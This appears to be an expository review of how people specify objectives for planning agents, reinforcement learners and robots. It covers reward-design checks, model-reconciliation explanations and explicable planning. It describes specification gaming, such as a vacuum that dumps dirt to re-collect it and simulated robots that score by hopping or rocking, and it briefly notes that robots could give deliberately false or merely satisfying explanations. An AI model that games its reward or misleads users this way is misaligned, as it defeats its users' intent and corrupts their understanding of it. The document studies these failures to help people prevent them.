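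A more radical change is to let users state properties they want their devices to have instead of writing rules. A system called AutoTap translates these properties into linear temporal logic (LTL), then writes the rules itself or repairs existing ones. In a user study, novices made significantly fewer mistakes this way than when they wrote trigger-action rules. The greenhouse owner, for instance, could say that the heater should be on only while it is cold outside, without having to realise that this requires a separate rule for switching it off.

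Other tools let people watch their rules run. The tool in *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) points out possible conflicts and simulates rules step by step. It helped 15 users find and understand problems. Similarly, PRogramAR uses augmented reality to show a simulation of a robot in the room where it will work. Seventeen people aged 18 to 83 used it to program a robot for three collaborative tasks. These small trials show that ordinary people can use such tools, but are weak evidence about how many errors the simulations prevent.

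### From following rules to making plans

A user who states a property in AutoTap no longer has to predict how the machine will execute a rule, but now has to predict how the software will satisfy the property, and may predict wrongly.

Suppose the greenhouse owner gives a planning agent this requirement:

`always (cold implies heater on)`

The owner's instruction doesn't cover warm weather. An agent that tries to send as few commands as possible will turn the heater on and leave it on forever. If the agent tries to save electricity instead, it will turn the heater off as soon as the cold spell ends, as the owner wanted. The owner may never have thought about whether the agent prefers to save commands or electricity.

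Requiring the heater to be off in warm weather removes that choice. But if "cold" means a thermometer reading below 5 °C, an agent able to move objects could bring the thermometer indoors, where the reading would never fall that low. The heater would then never run, and the plants would freeze even though both requirements were satisfied. A trigger-action rule would move the thermometer only if someone had written that action into it.

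The mistakes with "always" and "eventually" carry over to planning agents, because they change which behaviours the specification allows. The expectation that the machine will fill gaps sensibly also carries over, and its consequences can be worse, because a rule-following machine does nothing in a gap, whereas a planner may do whatever is most efficient. Mistakes about when a rule fires matter less if the user gives the agent a goal. A planner with the goal of having one pizza has no reason to order forty, although a standing instruction to order pizza near pizza shops could still lead to too many orders.

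The error rates in these studies do not apply to planners. Someone who specifies an objective has to consider every behaviour that would satisfy it, not just the one behaviour that a rule's author has to imagine, which suggests that errors would be more common with planners. This is an inference, because none of the studies compared the same people's predictions for rule-following machines and planners.

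Language models complicate Pea's diagnosis because they do interpret what people write. Andrao gave ChatGPT 56 home automation rules written by people with intellectual disabilities, some of them incomplete or hard to interpret. It recognised what the writer wanted in 27 cases. Newer models would probably do better, but an interpreter that fills some gaps correctly is harder to predict than one that fills none. If the system fills no gaps, the greenhouse owner can learn after one warm morning that the heater needs a rule for switching off. The owner has less reason to check a model that usually adds such a rule unasked, and may not notice when it doesn't.

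## Checking an objective before the agent runs

A user who doubts their own prediction can test an objective before the agent acts on it for real. The cheapest check needs only a list of behaviours and some arithmetic, while the others usually need a simulator, so it makes sense to do them in this order:

| Check | Errors it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the objective's ranking of behaviours with the user's | Reasoning errors about the behaviours on the list | Collecting varied examples and ranking them |
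| Preview what the agent does | Reasoning errors, and belief errors if the simulator is accurate | Training the agent, then watching it |
| Vary the environment on purpose | Errors that only some circumstances bring out | A supply of realistic environments and many more runs |

### Comparing rankings

A reward function puts behaviours in order, from the highest expected total to the lowest. The user has an order of preference too, and can compare the two without predicting which behaviour the agent will find. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measures how well they agree. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The user says which trajectory in each pair is better, and the reward's totals give a second verdict on the same pairs:

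$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the verdicts agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they are opposite. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only for the user. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

Their example is a self-driving car that gets 10 points for completing a drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. One of the four behaviours, a gamble, completes 90% of drives and crashes in the rest, so its expected score is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$.

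| Behaviour | Total | Reward's rank | User's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the drive | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Completes 90% of drives, crashes in 10% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Five of the six pairs agree, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. The pair that disagrees reveals the same fault that Knox and colleagues found in published driving rewards, and finding it here didn't require training a driving agent.

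The coefficient alone can mislead because it counts every pair equally, while an optimal agent chooses whichever behaviour the reward ranks first. Suppose the user and the reward rank $n$ behaviours in the same order, except for one loophole that the user ranks last and the reward ranks first. The rankings disagree only on the $n-1$ pairs that include the loophole, out of $n(n-1)/2$, so the coefficient is $1 - 4/n$. That is 0.67 for 12 behaviours and 0.96 for 100, although the agent would choose the loophole in both cases. A user should therefore check which pairs the rankings disagree on, starting with those that include the reward's top-ranked behaviour.

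Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, using the food-and-water world where Booth and colleagues' participants had struggled. The practitioners saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and repeatedly chose between two rewards. With no further help, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. One complained that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". The success rate was 93% when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and 95% when a diagram showed where the rankings differed.

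The study used the task's true score in place of a real expert, so the ranking contained no mistakes, and the study didn't count the time an expert would spend producing one. All 12 trajectories came from a single layout with food and water in adjacent corners, where most of Booth and colleagues' participants had written rewards that worked. Within that layout, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated at 0.83 with those from 1,200, and using 25 raised the correlation to 0.93.

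Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. For the sequel, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see 15 pairs of clips, an expert's preference in each pair, and the total reward each clip earned under their current weights. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five people's.

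The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The second group's average of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.20, which for five people means that one person's reward worked almost perfectly and the other four almost never worked. The coefficient also saved participants little work, since they adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it. When software learned the weights from the expert's preferences instead, the landing rate was 70%, about the same as for participants who had the coefficient.

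These trajectories came from agents that had already practised in a simulator. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) avoid that by inventing the outcomes. For pandemic rules, a user might choose between few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. The method draws these outcomes at random from plausible ranges and selects the pairs that leave the most doubt about the weights for the user to compare.

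Some of the combinations may be impossible, which could help a user with false beliefs. The vacuum cleaner's owner could say that they dislike "a lot of dirt collected, floor still dirty" even if nobody had thought of the vacuum cleaner dumping dirt. But in the experiments, a formula or a language model gave all the answers, so the results don't show how well people would answer such questions.

### Previewing behaviour

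A ranking covers only the behaviours on the list, but a preview can reveal others, because the agent searches for the best policy in the simulator and the user watches what it does. The owner who doesn't know that the machine can dump dirt would learn this from a few seconds of video. However, a preview shows only one policy, and others may score equally well. It can also look fine because the agent hasn't trained long enough to discover the loophole.

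Rare situations are harder to catch. If the decisive situation comes up in one run out of 1,000, a user who watches 20 random runs has a 2% chance of seeing it. To have a 95% chance, the user would have to watch about 3,000 runs. A computer can simulate that many, but nobody will watch them all, and a program can scan them for failures only if someone has defined what a failure looks like.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes algorithms that summarise a policy by showing only informative stretches of behaviour or *critical states*. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) define a critical state as one where acting at random would be much worse than acting well. They estimate the total reward the agent can expect after each action, and call the state critical if the best action's estimate exceeds the average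 by more than a threshold. For a driving agent, the difference is large when the car in front brakes hard and small on an empty road.

Researchers showed 60 people two driving policies with similar crash rates, one of which failed in a few simple traffic situations. Some people watched a minute of driving, some saw random states and some saw ten critical states. Only the last group was significantly more willing to take the wheel from the worse policy. In an earlier experiment with the video game Pong, people's trust fell sharply when they saw the agent make a wrong move in a critical state. Their trust didn't fall significantly when a state that should have been included was missing from the set they saw, so people may overlook a situation that the agent hasn't learned is important.

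Another difficulty is that the gaps depend on the objective, which may be wrong. In the two-square vacuum world, with points for dirt collected and a discount factor of 0.9, the gap is at least 0.42 wherever the machine sucks up dirt and at most 0.38 wherever it dumps dirt. A summary that starts with the largest gaps would therefore show the sucking first and might leave out the dumping.

Previews are also useful after a change. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people correct an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. Software then offered a replacement policy that fitted the corrections, and most participants could accept or reject it. People tended to assume their feedback had helped. They judged the change significantly more accurately when they saw both policies side by side on the board where the policies' scores differed most, especially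 if the new policy was worse. The researchers could find that board because they knew the true value of every ball. A user who is still unsure of the reward would have to look for boards where the behaviour differs and judge the results themselves.

### Changing the environment on purpose

A reward usually has to work in many environments, and an adjustment that fixes the agent's behavior in one can break it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) propose that the designer write a separate reward for each environment and let software combine them.

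Averaging the numbers would not work well, because they mean little outside the environment the designer chose them for. Suppose a robot has to cross open ground. In one environment the designer sets a penalty of 1 for grass and 5 for gravel, and in another 1 for gravel and 5 for mud. The penalties for gravel differ, but the resulting paths are consistent with a preference for grass over gravel and gravel over mud.

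The method therefore treats each reward as evidence about a common true reward, an idea taken from inverse reward design. If $\xi_i$ is the path that the designer's reward $\tilde\theta_i$ produces in environment $M_i$, then for any candidate true reward $\theta$,

$$P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i) \propto \exp\big(\beta R(\xi_i;\theta)\big)$$

$R(\xi_i;\theta)$ is the path's total under the candidate, and a higher $\beta$ means assuming a more accurate designer. The software normalises these probabilities, then multiplies them across environments and by a prior to get each candidate's plausibility. The robot then plans with the average of the candidates, weighted by plausibility.

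Thirty people in a grid world and 60 with a simulated robot arm compared designing a separate reward for each environment with writing one reward for all of them. Separate design took 51.4% less time on average. It also led to 69.8% less *regret*, the true reward lost by not behaving optimally, in new environments. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant types of terrain. The methods did about equally well when each environment contained only two types or all five.

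Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the reward was supposed to produce and let them adjust sliders until the robot followed it. The results are therefore weak evidence about users who have to decide for themselves what good behaviour looks like. The method also requires someone to choose the environments.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) give that job to the agent. Their software keeps a sample of candidate rewards that would explain the designer's choices so far. It then looks for an environment where the designer's next answer would narrow down the candidates the most. The designer sees how the car would drive there, revises the reward, and the process repeats.

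They tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. With simulated designers, the method found good rewards faster than picking environments at random or picking the most crowded roads. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a road with only two other cars where the simulated car still crashed. Crowded roads were less informative, probably because earlier revisions of the reward had already dealt with their difficulties. Fourteen robotics experts also designed rewards that led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, when they used the method.

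Some of the proposed environments exposed behaviour, such as narrowly missing another car, that broke none of the seven rules used to count violations. An automatic test would have passed this behaviour, but the experts could see that something was wrong. *CRED* (2026) also designs environments, but asks people which of the resulting behaviours they prefer, so they don't have to write a reward.

### The loop as a whole

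In practice, these checks form a loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) compares systems that use language models to write and revise rewards. A model proposes several rewards, and software may screen them for errors. The software then trains a policy on each remaining reward, evaluates the policies, selects the best and prompts the model for a revision. One system screens rewards by checking whether they rank stored successful runs above failed ones, which is a simple version of the ranking check. Training takes the most computation. A typical search in these experiments trained 40 policies, usually for a million simulated steps each.

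The loop improved the policies' scores, but it didn't bring the rewards closer to the ones supplied with the benchmarks. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, and rose in ten. The rewards didn't necessarily get worse, because the supplied ones had loopholes too. On tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, simple scripts could score well by making it hop backwards or rock in place.

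Two of the researchers watched videos of the policies to judge whether high scores meant good behaviour. Nine policies earned more than 75% of the supplied reward for walking or crawling, and all nine moved unnaturally. On another task, a robot meant to scratch an itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

Viewers can't see force in a video. Viewers' ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated at 0.78 with a benchmark's score on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks that involved assisting people. A preview should therefore display the measurements that matter, and the user has to know which ones those are.

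### Fitting the objective to the cases examined

The main objection to these checks is that they can produce an objective that merely passes them. Suppose the self-driving car's designer raises the penalty for a crash from 50 to 100 points. The gamble now has an expected total of $9 - 10 = -1$, so it ranks below parking, and the coefficient rises to a perfect 1. But the reward is still wrong, because a car that crashes in 5% of its drives averages $9.5 - 5 = 4.5$ points, more than a parked one. Booth and colleagues' overfitted rewards were a similar failure, except that the designers had fitted them to a learning algorithm rather than to an example.

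As a precaution, designers usually set some environments aside and look at them only once, at the end. This gives a fair test if those environments resemble the ones the agent will face. A designer who revises the reward after seeing the result needs a new set for the next test.

False beliefs are harder to guard against because they affect which cases the user thinks of. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's owner ranks cleaning both squares first, cleaning one second and doing nothing third. The dirt-collected reward gives these behaviours 1.81, 1 and 0 points, so the coefficient is 1. Endless dumping earns the most points, 5.26, but the owner would rank it last, so adding it lowers the coefficient to 0. An owner who doesn't know about dumping won't add it, and the coefficient will stay at 1.

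It therefore helps to let the agent's planner suggest behaviours and environments, as He and Dragan do. The user should also write down a prediction before each preview. Even if the behaviour is acceptable, a surprise reveals a false belief about the agent that could lead the user to misspecify the next objective. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses a stricter test of this kind, in which people predict a robot's actions in environments they haven't seen.

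None of this helps if the simulator contains the same mistake as the user. An engineer who doesn't know that the machine can dump dirt will build a simulator without that action, and every preview will end with a clean floor. He and Dragan assume a good model of the world and a realistic set of environments, and they acknowledge that obtaining such a set is an open problem. A short, supervised trial with the real machine would expose the dumping almost at once, but it would be much less likely to expose a fault that appears only in rare situations.

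## Correcting the user's beliefs about the agent

Users often lack a fact that is already in the agent's planning model. A vacuum cleaner that plans to dump its dirt must have dumping among its actions, even if its owner doesn't know it can do this. The machine could display its whole model, but most of it would be irrelevant to the owner's confusion. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to select the relevant facts, which they developed for robots whose plans look strange to the people working with them.

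### A plan that looks wrong

The method works with goals and plans. A model consists of the available actions, with their preconditions, effects and costs, together with the starting state and the goal. $\mathcal{M}^R$ is the robot's model and $\mathcal{M}^H$ is what the user believes it to be. $C(\pi, \mathcal{M})$ is the total cost of plan $\pi$ in model $\mathcal{M}$, which is infinite if the plan doesn't reach the goal there. $C^*_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. An explanation is needed when the robot's plan $\pi^*$ is optimal in its own model but not in the user's:

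$$C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^R) = C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R} \qquad\text{but}\qquad C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^H) \neq C^*_{\mathcal{M}^H}$$

The robot could switch to a plan the user expects, but such a plan may be expensive or impossible. *Model reconciliation* keeps the plan and changes the user's model instead. Each change brings one detail into line with the robot's model, by adding a fact the user lacks or removing one the user wrongly believes. Let $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$ be the user's model after the changes. They count as an explanation if the plan is now closer to optimal than it was before. There are three stricter standards:

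- A *complete* explanation makes the plan optimal in the user's model, so that $C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}$.
- A *minimally complete* explanation is a complete one with as few changes as possible.
- A *monotonic* explanation stays complete whichever of the remaining differences the user learns about later.

### A detour to the kitchen

Suppose a household robot has to get from its dock to the kitchen as quickly as possible. It takes six minutes to go through the dining room, and its user wonders why it didn't use the corridor. They agree about the dining room but differ on three other facts:

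| | Robot's model | User's model |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Blocked by a crate | Clear, takes 3 minutes |
| Living-room door | Open | Closed |
| Crossing the living room | 9 minutes, because of a thick rug | 4 minutes, if the door were open |

The user could learn any combination of these facts, which gives eight possible models:

| What the user has learned | Corridor | Living room | Dining room | Does the robot's route look best? |
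|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | Closed | 6 | No |
| Crate | Blocked | Closed | 6 | Yes |
| Door | 3 | 4 | 6 | No |
| Rug | 3 | Closed | 6 | No |
| Crate and door | Blocked | 4 | 6 | No |
| Crate and rug | Blocked | Closed | 6 | Yes |
| Door and rug | 3 | 9 | 6 | No |
| All three | Blocked | 9 | 6 | Yes |

To find a minimally complete explanation, the software searches through these models, starting from the user's:

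1. It finds the cheapest plan in the user's model. That is the corridor, at three minutes, so the robot's route isn't optimal there.
2. It makes three new models, each with one fact corrected, and puts them in a queue. Models with fewer corrections come first.
3. Among models with equally few corrections, it first tries those that affect an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the user expects. Only the crate does, because it affects the corridor.
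4. It finds the cheapest plan in the model with the crate. That is now the dining room, so the search stops and the explanation is "a crate is blocking the corridor".

The search would try sets of two facts only after every single fact had failed, so no complete explanation is smaller than the one it returns. A simpler method, which lists the differences that concern actions in the robot's own plan, would list nothing here because the user is already right about the dining room.

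Now suppose the user walks past the living room and sees that the door is open. This brings the user's model closer to the robot's. But the user is still wrong about the rug, so they now think the robot could have crossed the living room in four minutes, and the detour looks wrong again. While they thought the door was closed, their mistake about the rug didn't affect how they judged the detour.

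To find a monotonic explanation, the software starts from the robot's model and looks for the most facts it can leave out. The user will expect the robot to take the corridor if the explanation omits the crate, or the living room if it omits the rug. The software can leave out the door, because the dining room is the best route whether or not the user knows the door is open. Any larger omission would include the crate or the rug, so the software rejects it without checking. The smallest monotonic explanation therefore mentions the crate and the rug.

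Chakraborti and colleagues give a similar example with a real robot, the Fetch, which may topple over if it drives without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. Someone who thinks it can drive off right away will see no point in tucking the arm. Telling them that driving requires a tucked arm is a minimally complete explanation. If they later learn that driving also requires a lowered torso, they will think the robot has skipped a step, because they don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso too. The paper's monotonic explanation is that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. It omits the fact that driving requires a tucked arm, so a monotonic explanation need not contain the minimally complete one.

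The guarantee covers only facts in the robot's model, so a new false belief or someone moving the crate could still invalidate the explanation.

The search can be slow, because ten differences give 1,024 possible models and checking one means solving a planning problem. On four block-stacking problems, finding a minimally complete explanation took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, and 48 seconds to nearly two hours with ten. The explanations were short. In another test with blocks and ten differences, the minimally complete ones contained two or three facts and the monotonic ones three to five.

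### Studies with people

A follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), studied whether people explain plans in this way. Twenty-two students played a robot searching a disaster site. They saw the true map with the robot's route on it, next to a teammate's possibly inaccurate map. They marked changes on the teammate's map to show that the route worked and was the best available. Each student explained 12 routes.

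Twelve of the students could mark as much as they liked, and they mostly marked every difference. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can therefore produce such explanations, but the instructions almost stated the definition, so it remains unclear whether people would do it unprompted. Students were more convinced that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many in the first group added written comments.

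In a second experiment, participants played the human commander and judged whether the robot's plan was optimal or merely workable. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), a survey, reports that the explanations enabled them to tell the difference.

A correct model isn't always enough, however. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) reports a similar study with 27 people. When the robot's plan was optimal on the participant's own map, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, even though they lost points for asking. Model reconciliation would not have given them one, because it assumes that people can work out the best plan as well as the software can. Some may not have been able to see that the plan was optimal, or may just have wanted to be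 sure.

### When the agent is unsure what the user believes

The search also assumes that the robot knows the user's model. In practice, the robot would have to estimate it, for example from the user's behaviour. The 2020 survey describes an extension that looks for an explanation that works for every model the user might have. In the kitchen example, the robot may not know whether the user has noticed that the living-room door is open. Mentioning only the crate works only if the user thinks the door is closed, while mentioning the crate and the rug works in both cases. This is the same explanation that protected against a later discovery. The approach can also produce one explanation for several users with different beliefs.

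Another extension assigns probabilities to the user's beliefs. In *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024), an explanation must make the claim in question more probable to the user. If the explanation contradicts something the user believes, it must also identify a belief to give up.

An explanation can be logically complete and still fail to convince, as one of the paper's examples shows when slightly adapted to the corridor. Suppose the user remembers walking down the corridor this morning and is fairly sure that this means it can't be blocked. They think there is a 50% chance that the detour was sensible. The robot says, "The corridor is blocked, and if it is blocked, the detour is sensible." If the user accepted both statements, they would be certain that the detour was sensible, but given what they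 remember, they think there is only about a 10% chance that both are true. The robot therefore also has to deny that walking down the corridor this morning means it is clear now, for example by saying that a crate arrived at noon. In the model, if the user accepts that they walked down the corridor and that it is nevertheless blocked, the probability they give the robot's explanation rises to 50%.

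The last extension spreads the facts out over time. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that a long explanation is hard to absorb all at once, so the robot should give each part when it becomes relevant. They tested three versions:

- After each part, the user's expected plan matches the robot's from the beginning up to the current point, and later parts must not undo this.
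- Only the robot's next action has to match, on the assumption that a busy user won't reconsider earlier ones.
- The robot's actions so far have to match the beginning of any one of the plans that the user would consider equally good.

In one experiment, 150 people recruited online supervised a simulated Mars rover and were asked to flag questionable actions while also solving spatial puzzles. Their introduction to the task left out some facts, such as the rover's limited storage and its camera's need for calibration. The rover's plan had 30 actions, two of which were random errors.

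| Explanation | People | Actions flagged | Actions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 19 | 7.3 | 80% |
| Same facts, at evenly spread times | 19 | 8.8 | 75% |
| Match all actions so far | 20 | 5.3 | 86% |
| Match the next action | 18 | 5.3 | 85% |
| Match any equally good plan | 18 | 4.9 | 87% |

People who received facts when they became relevant did significantly better than the other two groups, and the three versions of this approach worked about equally well. People who received the same facts at arbitrary times did worst, so splitting up the explanation didn't help by itself.

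The improvement came from participants questioning fewer sound actions, which Zakershahrak and colleagues interpret as greater trust. But they discarded 56 of the 150 responses for failing to identify the planted errors, so the study is poor evidence about whether explanations make people overlook real mistakes. Timing is also a problem for someone who still has to choose an objective, because an explanation that arrives just before step 20 is too late if step 5 did something the user can't undo.

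### From accepting the plan to changing the objective

All this work is about making a plan for a fixed goal understandable. But the same information could lead users to change the goal.

The vacuum cleaner's owner rewards it for collecting dirt, unaware that it can also dump dirt. Model reconciliation, adapted to rewards, would reveal the dump action. Endlessly dumping and re-collecting dirt would then be optimal in both the owner's model and the robot's, so the explanation would be complete. It would also show the owner that the reward is a bad one. In the terms of Expectation Alignment, the reward was human-sufficient only until the explanation was given. An owner who reasons correctly will replace it, perhaps with a reward for clean squares.

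Reconciling the user's model with the agent's fixes only belief errors. If the user made a reasoning error instead, the two models already agree. The 2020 survey also describes attempts to help users reason, such as by simplifying the model or pointing out a subgoal that their preferred plan would miss.

The experiments above don't test whether explanations lead people to choose better objectives. Their participants explained or judged plans for tasks the experimenters set, so they had no objective of their own to revise. A direct test would have people choose an objective, tell some of them the facts they were missing and others irrelevant facts, and count how many in each group switched to an objective that worked.

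Some applications come closer, such as a tool mentioned in the survey that helps people who write planning models when a model has no solution or gives unexpected ones. These people do revise a specification, although it describes the world and the available actions as well as the goal. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) uses model reconciliation to explain why a problem has no solution in systems that combine discrete steps with continuous quantities, such as the water level in a tank. Such an explanation gives the user a natural reason to reconsider the goal, because there is no plan to accept.

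### The facts that an explanation leaves out

A minimal explanation can persuade the user that a plan makes sense without correcting all their mistaken beliefs about the agent. Chakraborti and colleagues regard this as an advantage, much as doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors, and schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. A list of every mistaken belief could also be too long to read. This is a good defence if the user only wants to know whether the plan makes sense. It is weaker if the user can still change the objective, because that user, like a patient choosing between treatments, needs to hear about the alternatives.

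Suppose the dining room has a new white carpet that the user wants the robot to avoid. They never said so because they expected the robot to use the corridor. After hearing about the crate, they understand the detour but still dislike it. They consider banning the robot from the dining room, but they think the living-room door is closed and that a ban would leave the robot no way to reach the kitchen. They put up with the detour, although the robot could have gone through the living room in nine minutes.

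The monotonic explanation doesn't help because it mentions the crate and the rug but not the door. The door doesn't affect whether the dining room is the fastest route, but it is the only fact that would show the user a ban is possible. An explanation meant to help someone choose an objective would therefore have to select facts by a different standard, such as whether they would change the user's choice.

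The robot's choice of minimal explanation may also matter. There can be several of the same size, and the 2020 survey cites a study in which people valued some more than others, even though the theory treats them as equivalent.

### When the agent is wrong

Model reconciliation moves the user's beliefs towards the agent's, which is an improvement only if the agent is right. If a robot hasn't noticed that someone removed a crate that was in its way, a complete explanation will make the user falsely believe the crate is still there. The user might then relax a good objective to allow for it.

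Vasileiou and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the explanation comes from the agent's perspective, and the agent takes its own model to be accurate. That shows why an agent would give such an explanation, but not why the user should believe it. Chakraborti and colleagues have a better answer, that the user can reject the update and try to get the robot's model changed instead, but their algorithm doesn't include such a negotiation. If the robot said how it knew about the crate and when it had last checked, the user could judge whether the information was out of date.

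A robot could also give a deliberately false explanation. The original method allows only changes that agree with the robot's model. Without that restriction, the same search could find whichever falsehood most easily makes a plan look good, and Sreedharan and colleagues devote a chapter of their book to this kind of deception. False explanations can also arise unintentionally. One version of the method has no model of the user and instead learns from people's reactions which facts make the robot's actions seem reasonable. The 2020 survey warns that this version may produce explanations that users find satisfying rather than ones that are true.

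### When the user is right

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, by Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), the user asks a *contrastive* question of the form "why A rather than B?" The software adds B to the planning problem as a constraint, solves the new problem, and shows the result next to the original plan. This approach doesn't assume that the user is the one who has to change. The user can accept either plan, add another constraint, or reject everything the planner offers. The software doesn't need to know what the user believes, but the user and the software need a shared vocabulary for actions and objects.

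In one example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry move two pallets in about 20 units of time (the paper doesn't specify the unit). The user asks why Tom doesn't load the second pallet. The software creates a new fact, "Tom has loaded the second pallet", which only that action can make true, and adds it to the goal. Any plan that reaches the new goal must therefore include the action. The best plan the planner finds takes about 23.5 units, so the user can see that having Tom load the second pallet would slow the robots down.

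This approach handles the white carpet well and complements model reconciliation. If the user asks, "Why go through the dining room?", the software looks for a plan that avoids it and finds the nine-minute route through the living room. The user learns that this route takes three minutes longer and can decide whether sparing the carpet is worth it. Krarup and colleagues note that users can add constraints in this way to satisfy preferences that the original problem left out. But if the user asks, "Why not use the corridor?", the software finds no plan and can't explain why, whereas model reconciliation would reveal the crate.

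People seem to ask such questions readily. Fifteen participants watched videos of plans for three tasks and asked 168 questions, about 90% of which were contrastive questions about a particular decision. They most often asked why the plan included some action at all (75 questions), as in the question about the dining room.

The planner may also have missed a better plan. Model reconciliation assumes that the agent's plan is optimal, but planners often can't guarantee this on hard problems. When Krarup and colleagues added randomly generated constraints to their harder test problems, many of the resulting plans were better than the originals. In the most extreme case, the plan's duration fell from about 256 to 171. A constraint can't create a better plan, so the shorter plan was already available and the planner hadn't found it in the time allowed. A user who knows something about the task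 might choose more helpful constraints than random ones.

A study of the full system compared two groups of ten volunteers who questioned the warehouse plan until they were satisfied. One group saw the differences and costs highlighted, and the other saw only the two plans side by side. The first group's median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the second. The reported p-value of about 0.0000001 is too small for a t-test on 20 people with these results, so the test probably counted every rating as if it came from a different person. Satisfaction ratings also don't show whether users understood the plan or ended up with a better one.

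A constraint also fixes only the plan the user is looking at. Krarup and colleagues warn that the restricted problem may not give a satisfactory plan from a different starting state or for a different goal. The vacuum cleaner's owner could ask, "Why dump the dirt?", and then forbid dumping. But the machine would still earn points for collecting dirt, and if it could open the front door, it might start bringing dirt in from the garden.

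## Planning behaviour that the user expects

Instead of correcting the user's beliefs, an agent can behave as the user predicts. Planning researchers call behaviour *explicable* if it is close to what the user's model of the agent predicts. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, proposed that the robot choose the plan $\pi$ that minimises

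$$C(\pi, \mathcal{M}^R) + \lambda\, D(\pi)$$

$C(\pi, \mathcal{M}^R)$ is the plan's cost in the robot's own model. $D(\pi)$ is its distance from the plan the user expects, or from the nearest one if the user would expect several. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much extra cost the robot accepts to bring its plan closer to an expected one. The robot considers only plans that it can carry out and that reach the goal.

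Suppose a crate blocks the robot's corridor to the kitchen, unknown to the user, but the robot can push it aside and use the corridor, which takes ten minutes. One simple distance between two plans is 1 minus the number of actions they share divided by the number of different actions in the two together. The user expects the robot to enter the corridor and then drive from there to the kitchen, which is two actions. Pushing the crate adds a third, so that plan's distance from the expected one is $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$. The other routes share no actions with the expected plan, so their distance is 1.

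| Plan | Minutes | Distance | Total if λ = 3 | Total if λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining room | 6 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| Living room | 9 | 1 | 12 | 18 |
| Push the crate, then corridor | 10 | 1/3 | 11 | 13 |

The robot pushes the crate if $\lambda$ is above 6 and otherwise goes through the dining room.

Distance can also be measured by how much worse a plan looks in the user's model than the best plan there. The dining room looks three minutes worse than the corridor. The user doesn't think there is a crate to push, so the plan to push it looks impossible and its distance is infinite. With this measure, the robot takes the dining room however large $\lambda$ is.

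### Explicable, predictable and legible

Two related terms, *predictable* and *legible*, are easy to confuse with explicable. Sreedharan and colleagues trace them to work on robot motion that Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa published in 2013, and define all three for planning:

| Behaviour | What the user knows beforehand | What the behaviour achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable | The goal | It matches a plan the user expects |
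| Predictable | The goal and the robot's actions so far | It leaves few ways for the plan to continue |
| Legible | Several goals the robot might have | It shows which one the robot is pursuing |

If two routes around a table are equally short, either is explicable, but the user can't predict which one the robot will take. A robot that enters a long passage with no side doors is predictable from then on, even if going that way makes no sense. If the user doesn't know whether the robot is heading for the kitchen or the bathroom next door, a robot going to the kitchen can be legible by veering towards it early, although this makes its path longer.

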